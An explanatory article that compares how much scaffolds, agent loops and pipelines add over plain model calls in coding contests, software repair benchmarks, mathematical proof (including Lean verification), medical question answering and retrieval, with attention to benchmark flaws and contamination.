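| One answer, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One answer, after contest training | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, one round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 468 | 502 |

Training added 161 points to Nano's score, and GenCorrect added another 177. Ultra started out stronger and had less contest training, which added only 31 points, but it gained more from GenCorrect, at 198 points. The rounds after the first supplied both feedback and hundreds of extra samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback alone contributed. None of the ten models that the researchers tested with one answer per problem reached gold. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%, or 396 points.

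In August 2026, the team ran an adapted version of Ultra during that year's olympiad, under the human contestants' time and submission limits but without official supervision. It scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human. The researchers had compressed the model to generate more answers in the time available, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They judged that the extra answers would outweigh the drop in quality. The system could use up to 760 high-end NVIDIA processors, so it competed on equal terms with the humans only in time and submissions.

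Single models have still improved a great deal. With one answer per problem on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of recent contest problems, Ficek and colleagues raised Nano's score from 17.6% to 71.6% by training alone, and GLM-5.2 scored 83.8%. Single attempts succeeded less often on hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 91.8% of the easy problems from the second quarter of 2025 and 23.1% of the hard ones.

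A small test in November 2026 suggests that a current model can do more alone, provided it can run code. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, describes giving three models a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved five days earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each with a single prompt and some ability to run commands, returned programs in 12 and 15 minutes. Both programs agreed with a slow reference solution on every small test case, although the testers didn't submit them to the official judge. The testers had turned off Claude Opus 5.5's tools for its first run, and it returned no solution, only a command to write and run a brute-force program that would check its idea. One run per model is too few to show which is best, but Claude's failed run suggests how much reasoning models now rely on running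 code.

### Repairing real software

Contest programs are short and self-contained. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, instead uses bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the system receives the text of a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests used for grading. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

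An agent for this work runs the same loop as in the login example. It finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and revises. It typically also writes a short program that reproduces the bug. Because the grading tests are hidden, the agent's own tests are an imperfect verifier.

The first systems had no such loop. In *SWE-bench* (October 2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose files that shared words with the report, and the model wrote a fix in one call. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

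*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, May 2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop and gave it commands designed for a language model, including an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The system solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench benchmark. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the same model solved 2.7% with retrieval alone, 11.0% as an agent with an ordinary command shell, and 18.0% with the special commands. The loop with an ordinary shell added about eight percentage points, and the special commands added another seven.

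Two months later, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, July 2024) did better without letting the model choose its next step. Its fixed pipeline had the model narrow the search from files to functions to lines, sampled several fixes, and selected one using tests and a vote. With GPT-4o, a newer model than SWE-agent's, it solved 32.0% of Lite tasks for about $0.70 each. The fixed pipeline suited models that were poor at choosing their own steps. OpenAI used it to test its early reasoning model o1-preview because, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the company hadn't trained that model to run code or edit files.

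Simple loops became competitive once models had such training. In July 2025, the SWE-agent developers released mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is a command shell. It solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human engineers had checked. The plain shell agent of 2024 worked in much the same way but solved only 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite. The difference between the test sets is too small to explain a gap this wide, so most of it must come from better models. Execution feedback contributed much of the performance of both agents, but the newer models used it far better.

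### What SWE-bench scores mean in late 2026

SWE-bench scores have risen so far that flaws in the tests now matter as much as differences between systems. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

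Those flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved every task except the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points above the record.

The other problem is contamination, which means that the test material was in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention.

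OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task if, for example, its tests accept an incomplete fix.

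A small difference between two scaffolds on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The early gains from the agent loop are more reliable because they were large and the comparisons used the same model.

### AlphaEvolve

In some programming tasks, the aim is to find the best program possible and not just a correct one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a system for tasks of this kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes the loop that follows, in its account from 2026:

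1. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system adds the best correct programs to the database, and the loop starts again.

A system that kept only the highest-scoring program could get stuck on one approach. AlphaEvolve therefore also preserves variety, for instance by evolving several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each length.

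AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that works for complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. A computer can check such a method exactly, so the verifier here is perfect.

In *AlphaEvolve* (June 2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured the effect on two mathematical problems, one of them matrix multiplication. Results got worse when the system sampled repeatedly from the original program instead of building on its earlier successes, when it used only a small language model, and when the prompts left out background on the problem. AlphaEvolve therefore gained from both the search and the model.

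Developers soon built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. With matched settings and budgets, it also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems, which is evidence that the design of the search affects results. Newer systems include EvoX, a March 2026 project that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists as "meta-evolution".

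Some coding contests reward the best score rather than a single correct answer. Sakana AI's agent, which used several leading models, finished ahead of 804 human participants in one such contest, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. The computation cost $1,300.

All of these systems depend on an automatic scorer, and writing a good one can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to specify and adjusting how the system scored the programs the language model proposed.

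## How much do systems add in mathematics?

A system like AlphaEvolve needs someone to write a scorer for each new task, but proofs already have a general scorer, the proof assistant. This is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) uses it mainly because its checked library, Mathlib, already contains so much mathematics.

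The first AI systems to win medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) relied on symbolic software of this kind. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems with full proofs. Since 2025, language models have also written olympiad proofs without such software.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry alternates between two components. A symbolic engine derives facts using fixed rules of geometry, and a language model suggests new points to add to the figure. A simple example is the proof that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

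1. The engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until nothing new follows. Suppose it hasn't reached the target.
2. The language model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again. It now has BD = CD and AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The two triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the target were still missing, the model would propose another point, and the loop would continue.

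The engine can't add new points itself, because pure deduction doesn't introduce new objects, as the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out. The language model that suggests the points doesn't have to be reliable. Every deduction comes from the engine, so a useless point wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%. The newer system has a faster engine, a broader formal language and a new Gemini-based language model trained on about ten times as much data. Because these all changed together, the 30-point gain can't be credited to any one of them.

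Removing a component is more informative, and in the narrow field of olympiad geometry, the language model was easier to replace than the engine. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the original engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the language model's suggestions. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which also reached gold-medal level but uses hand-written rules of thumb instead of a language model. When its engine fails, HAGeo tries a series of constructions made from midpoints, reflections and intersections of lines and circles, and reruns the engine for each.

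### AlphaProof

Few areas of mathematics have a compact set of rules like the one for olympiad geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built for algebra and number theory. The company modelled it on AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

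An unfinished Lean proof has a list of goals still to be proved. AlphaProof proposes a next step, and Lean either rejects it or carries it out and returns the new list. These responses guide AlphaProof's search through many possible sequences of steps. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and Lean has verified it. The model then trains on the successful proofs so that it proposes better steps in later searches.

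This training needs a huge number of problems written in Lean. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A translation that changed a problem's meaning could still be useful practice, because Lean can check a proof of any Lean statement.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also learns while answering. It generates many variants of the problem, tries to prove them and trains on the results before returning to the original, so its training is hard to separate from its test-time computation.

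At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as the first silver-medal performance by an AI system. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. However, the systems didn't work under the same conditions as students, because people first translated the problems into formal language for them and they took up to three days on some problems.

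### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal threshold with proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's experimental system worked for the same two sessions as the students, without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's entry got the same score, and only 26 of the 630 students did better.

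A system can work without tools and still make more than one call. Google DeepMind's entry used Deep Think, a Gemini mode that explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them. OpenAI published its proofs but not the number of attempts behind them. The results show that a system could win gold without Lean or a geometry engine, but they don't show whether one chain of reasoning would have been enough.

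The best-documented attempt on the 2025 problems used models that were available to the public. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, turned off web search, code execution and all other tools, and had one model play every role:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching a final answer.
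2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate call, it acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. An optional call reviews that list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

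The second step helped partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft. Another call gave it another 32,768.

MathArena, an independent evaluator, produced the IMO baseline by having each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the most promising one for human grading. It also ran Huang and Yang's published code on the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC).

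| Contest in 2025 | Model | Baseline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO | Grok-4 | 21.4% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO | GPT-5 | 38.1% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMC | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% (model alone) | 94.5% |

Huang and Yang argue that the comparison shows what their pipeline alone contributes. The gap is too large to dismiss, and the baseline is a fairer comparison than a single answer would be. But they didn't match the computation used by the pipeline and the baseline. They repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times to get correct solutions. Even a run with no corrections takes at least seven calls: a draft, a revision and five checks. If every call used its full allowance, the baseline's 32 drafts would use about as much computation as four or five such runs. Easy problems may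 have needed fewer runs than that, and hard ones many more.

In early experiments with Gemini, the prompts also gave hints, suggesting induction for the first problem and analytic geometry for the second. The pipeline later solved both without hints, but it used more compute. It failed on the sixth problem with all three models.

The IMC result is better evidence that the method works in general, because outsiders ran the code on a contest held after the code was released. Among the 434 human participants, Gemini would have ranked 92nd on its own and third with the pipeline. Neither test separates the effect of the written criticism from that of more computation. Huang and Yang report that their verifier rarely missed a critical error, but they base this on long use, not a measured error rate.

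### Research problems in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The amount of machinery around the model varied enormously.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000.

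Those three hours exclude failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or about one in eleven. If the failed attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, each success took about 32 hours, counting the failures. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved another 27% in special cases.

A single agent is much simpler than AlphaProof, but it isn't necessarily a model working alone. Its three hours of computation could include many calls and several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. One of the most important results, the model's proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above ⅞, also didn't come from the standard procedure. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced,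 and the Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial ones on the line with real part ½.

A prompt can contain some of the expertise that earlier developers put into scaffolds. In July 2026, OpenAI released the prompt behind a proof of a 50-year-old conjecture. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt's "quirky tricks" for getting a chatbot to work on mathematics. In the article, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects that more supposedly hard problems will turn out to have easy solutions. A good model may need little help beyond the question itself to solve such problems.

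At the other extreme, OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for its work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The agents exchanged intermediate results, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. OpenAI also used single agents around the same time, but comparing the two approaches doesn't show how much the ten thousand agents added, because the problems were different and OpenAI didn't report a single agent's result on Navier-Stokes with the same amount of computation.

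The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) also used a system built around someone else's model. In November, it proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials that take strings of bits as input and have values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. If the polynomial has degree d and variance v, the theorem guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, no matter how many bits there are.

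The theorem applies to quantum computing because a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that, if their conjecture held, an ordinary computer could estimate this probability for most inputs without reading many more bits. The theorem therefore rules out exponential savings in reads for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most experts hadn't expected such savings to exist.

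PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, using several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, which Lean accepted. The system then improved the result twice. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, and a PSI employee reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. PSI's account doesn't include a run of the same model without the system, so the system's contribution is unknown.

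A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed later that month. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, credits it to Alpöge and Anthropic. An unreleased version of Claude had earlier failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that it raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros satisfying the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

The models themselves have improved quickly on benchmarks. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI presents the score, rounded to 98%, as an achievement of the model. The score is so close to 100% that this benchmark can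 no longer show whether a more elaborate system would do better.

### Finding a proof and establishing that it is right

A proof checker can help a system find a proof, and it can verify the finished proof. AlphaProof used Lean for both. Recent systems often find proofs without it.

The 2025 olympiad entries and Huang and Yang's pipeline worked entirely in ordinary language. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems where, it said, the main question had "seen no progress" for at least ten years. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the company spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs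 into Lean. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code when they appeared, and OpenAI planned to add more as it became available.

A proof checker may still have contributed to these discoveries indirectly. A model trained on checked proofs could have learned to avoid steps that Lean would reject, and PSI's system may have tested partial results in Lean before it had the full proof. But a strong reasoning model can evidently find a new proof without using a checker as it works.

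Verifying a proof is different, because a model can overlook its own subtle mistake again when it checks its work. OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

Lean code on its own isn't a guarantee either, because a checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers is false because a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Lean accepts this version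 as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

A worse case is a Lean statement that is true and easy to prove but isn't the theorem in the paper. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems concerned, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Mistranslated problems were harmless when AlphaProof used them for practice, but here a mistranslation would mean that the wrong theorem had been certified.

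How hard a statement is to check depends on the subject. The Lean statement of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for error. The startup Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which aren't in Mathlib. The definitions come from an AI-generated library, and Xena's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is correct was that Axiom's system had proved it.

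Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The blog's writer ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had at least one bug in the part that decides whether a proof is valid.

AI now does much of the work of preparing a proof for this check. Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to formalise their own results. The model writes the Lean proof and can correct it after each error message, so Lean again guides a search, here for a formal version of a known argument. Only the small, fixed program that accepts or rejects the proof and a person who understands the statement remain outside the model, and neither is needed while the model looks for the original idea.

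In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a new benchmark that avoids the translation problem by fixing the Lean statements in advance. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Running the same model in different scaffolds on these problems would provide the equal-cost comparison that the famous proofs of 2026 lack.

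## How much do systems add in question answering?

In question answering, a system usually can't check an answer by running a program such as a test suite or a proof checker. How much the system can help depends on why the model would get the question wrong.

An exam question might describe a patient's symptoms and test results and ask for the diagnosis. A large model has usually learned the relevant medicine in training, so a system can help mainly by improving its reasoning. But if a patient asks what dose her doctor prescribed yesterday, reasoning can't produce the answer, so the system has to fetch it from her records.

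### Medprompt

Medprompt, one of the Berkeley post's examples, is a system for answering exam questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues built it at Microsoft to see whether GPT-4, a general model, could beat models with extra medical training (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five sample questions and answers in its prompt, and 90.2% with Medprompt.

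Medprompt first has GPT-4 answer a large set of practice questions and write out its reasoning. It keeps the reasoning only if the final answer is right. For each exam question, it then uses three techniques:

1. **Similar examples.** An embedding model turns every question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system compares the new question's vector u with each stored vector v by their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The five closest practice questions go into the prompt.
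2. **Self-written reasoning.** Each of the five comes with the reasoning GPT-4 wrote for it, which leads GPT-4 to reason through the new question in the same way.
3. **Shuffled options.** The system asks the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and returns the most common answer. GPT-4 can favour an option because of its position, and shuffling spreads that bias across the answers.

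The reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and the examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues call these figures approximate because they added the techniques one after another, and a different order would have divided the gain differently. The figures add up to 7.8 points, not the full 8.8. This may be because the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4, while Medprompt ran on the newer GPT-4 Turbo, according to a note in the researchers' later paper. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer model.

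With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% using reasoning written by clinical experts. Extra computation, in the form of 20 examples and 11 votes, raised the score only from 90.2% to 90.6%.

Developers who try many prompts on one test can end up with a prompt that suits only that test. To check for this, the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions in each of nine medical test sets until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. Outside medicine, it scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a plain prompt on eight exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, compared with a gain of 7.1 points on the medical sets.

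In 2023, Medprompt also beat Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training, using only a few calls to a general model with good examples. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA with a procedure that could make 44 calls per question.

### A reasoning model without Medprompt

That advantage lasted less than a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the same kinds of exam questions, using a plain prompt with no examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

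| Test | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4 | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 76.4 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 85.6 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 89.1 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

Of these tests, Medprompt stayed ahead only on clinical knowledge. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised it.

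The researchers then tried Medprompt's techniques on o1-preview:

- **Examples** did harm. A prompt with five examples clearly lowered the MedQA score, and across all the tests, examples hurt on average. They may have confused the model.
- **Prompts for written reasoning** were no longer necessary, because OpenAI had trained the model to reason before answering. OpenAI advised developers not to ask for it.
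- **Voting with shuffled options** improved the score on every test.

A sentence in the prompt could also change how much computation the model used. When the researchers told o1-preview to take as much time as it needed, it generated more reasoning and tended to score higher than when they told it the question was an emergency.

On MedQA, o1-preview was both more accurate and cheaper than the original Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo. But Medprompt was still useful with GPT-4o, a cheaper model. At October 2024 prices, answering all the MedQA questions cost about $5 using GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt, for 88% accuracy. GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and reached 92%. Taking a vote among five o1-preview answers to each question cost about $500 and reached 96%.

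This is good evidence that training absorbed part of the system. Training replaced the technique that had added the most and made another harmful, but voting remained useful. MedQA can't show much about later systems, because some of its questions have wrong answer keys or missing information, and 96% may already be close to the highest possible score.

### The diagnostic orchestrator

Unlike an exam taker, a doctor isn't given all the facts needed for an answer and has to decide which ones to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on this task using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI starts with a short description of the patient, and at each turn it can ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis.

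A second model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what the AI asks for. If the AI orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the AI was on the wrong track. A third model grades the diagnosis, and software estimates the cost of the tests.

Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on the next action. The table compares versions of the system with OpenAI's o3 model alone.

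| System | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels, with a final panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel without a budget scored 3.3 points higher than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain from several panels was significant, but it came from comparing several runs and a final selection with a single run of o3. A fairer comparison would have used several runs of o3 alone, with the same kind of selection.

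Weaker models gained more. MAI-DxO added 11 points on average across models from several companies. The gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel gave weaker models a structure for medical reasoning that they struggled to produce on their own.

Even with o3, the panel saved significantly on tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

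However, o3 alone was prompted to "ask for enough questions and tests", with no mention of cost, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money. Prompting o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of the same saving.

Microsoft also compared the system with 21 doctors, who diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. They were generalists, and the researchers had told them not to use search engines or other outside resources. o3 alone was about four times as accurate as the doctors, so the model accounts for most of the system's lead over them. The test included no healthy patients, so it doesn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in healthy people.

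### From a query to a cited answer

In the diagnosis test, the AI could get any missing fact by asking for it. Most systems have to find the facts in a large collection of documents. Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how much parental leave she can take. A typical retrieval pipeline works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the company's documents into passages and stores a vector for each, as Medprompt did with practice questions.
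2. The retriever turns the employee's question into a vector and finds the 50 passages with the most similar vectors.
3. A slower model, called a reranker, compares each passage with the question and keeps the best five.
4. The scaffold adds those five passages to the prompt, each with a label. The model writes an answer and cites the labels.
5. In some systems, another call checks that each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

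Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, applied retrieval to scientific literature, where an answer may have to combine findings from several papers.

Each step can fail. The collection may contain only last year's leave policy. Splitting a document may separate "16 weeks" from the heading that limits it to staff in another country. The retriever may rank a passage that repeats the words of the question above one that answers it. The model may ignore the right passage and answer from memory, or cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. An employee can catch an unsupported claim by opening the citation, but the citation won't show her that a newer policy exists.

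An overall accuracy score combines all these failures. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the necessary evidence. If the model is right with probability a when it has the evidence and b when it doesn't, then:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

A better retriever raises r, while a better model raises a and perhaps b. Measuring these effects separately requires knowing which documents contain the evidence, which is impractical on the open web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore adapts BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, to a fixed collection of documents. People checked which documents support each answer, and the collection includes misleading documents that resemble the supporting ones. Researchers can then change the retriever while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse.

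### Search on and search off

Search can make a model less accurate. In the *ReAct* experiments, PaLM did slightly worse on HotpotQA when it could search Wikipedia than when it answered directly.

Newer models can have the same problem if the search fails. In one experiment, researchers left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the answer. All the models then did worse than they had with no search tool. MiniMax M2.5's coverage over four attempts fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. More than half of the agents' search queries began with information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a document. The agents often used search to confirm an answer they already had, and they seem to have dropped right answers they couldn't confirm.

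In terms of the formula, b can be lower than c, the model's accuracy with no search tool. Search then improves accuracy only if:

r > (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without search, 90% when search finds the evidence and 10% when it doesn't. Search then improves accuracy only if it finds the evidence for more than 37.5% of the questions. Accuracy rises to 66% if search finds the evidence for 70% of them, but falls to 34% if it does so for only 30%.

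Measuring how much search adds requires the model's score without search as a baseline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes this baseline in its comparison of commercial search services. The baseline is one direct call to the model. In the other runs, an agent uses the same model in a loop with one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages.

The model is GPT-5.6 Luna, set to medium reasoning. Artificial Analysis reports that without search it averages 33 out of 100 across two search benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, and a test of factual knowledge, at a cost of only $0.0029 per task. If a system scored 60, search and the loop would together add 27 points.

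The agent loop can use far more computation than the single call, so the comparison doesn't control for computation. This matters less in question answering than in mathematics, because reasoning for longer can't give a model a fact it never learned.

Web search brings another problem, because the answers to public benchmarks are online. On three common benchmarks, including SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, search agents found copies of the test with its answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions. This is too few to explain a large gain from search, but it could explain a difference of one or two points between two leading systems.

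### Retrieval or a longer prompt

If all the relevant documents fit into the prompt, the system can include them and skip retrieval. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google began offering to selected users in October 2026, accepts up to a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. That is enough for many contracts or a small company's handbook, but not for the records of a large business or the whole scientific literature.

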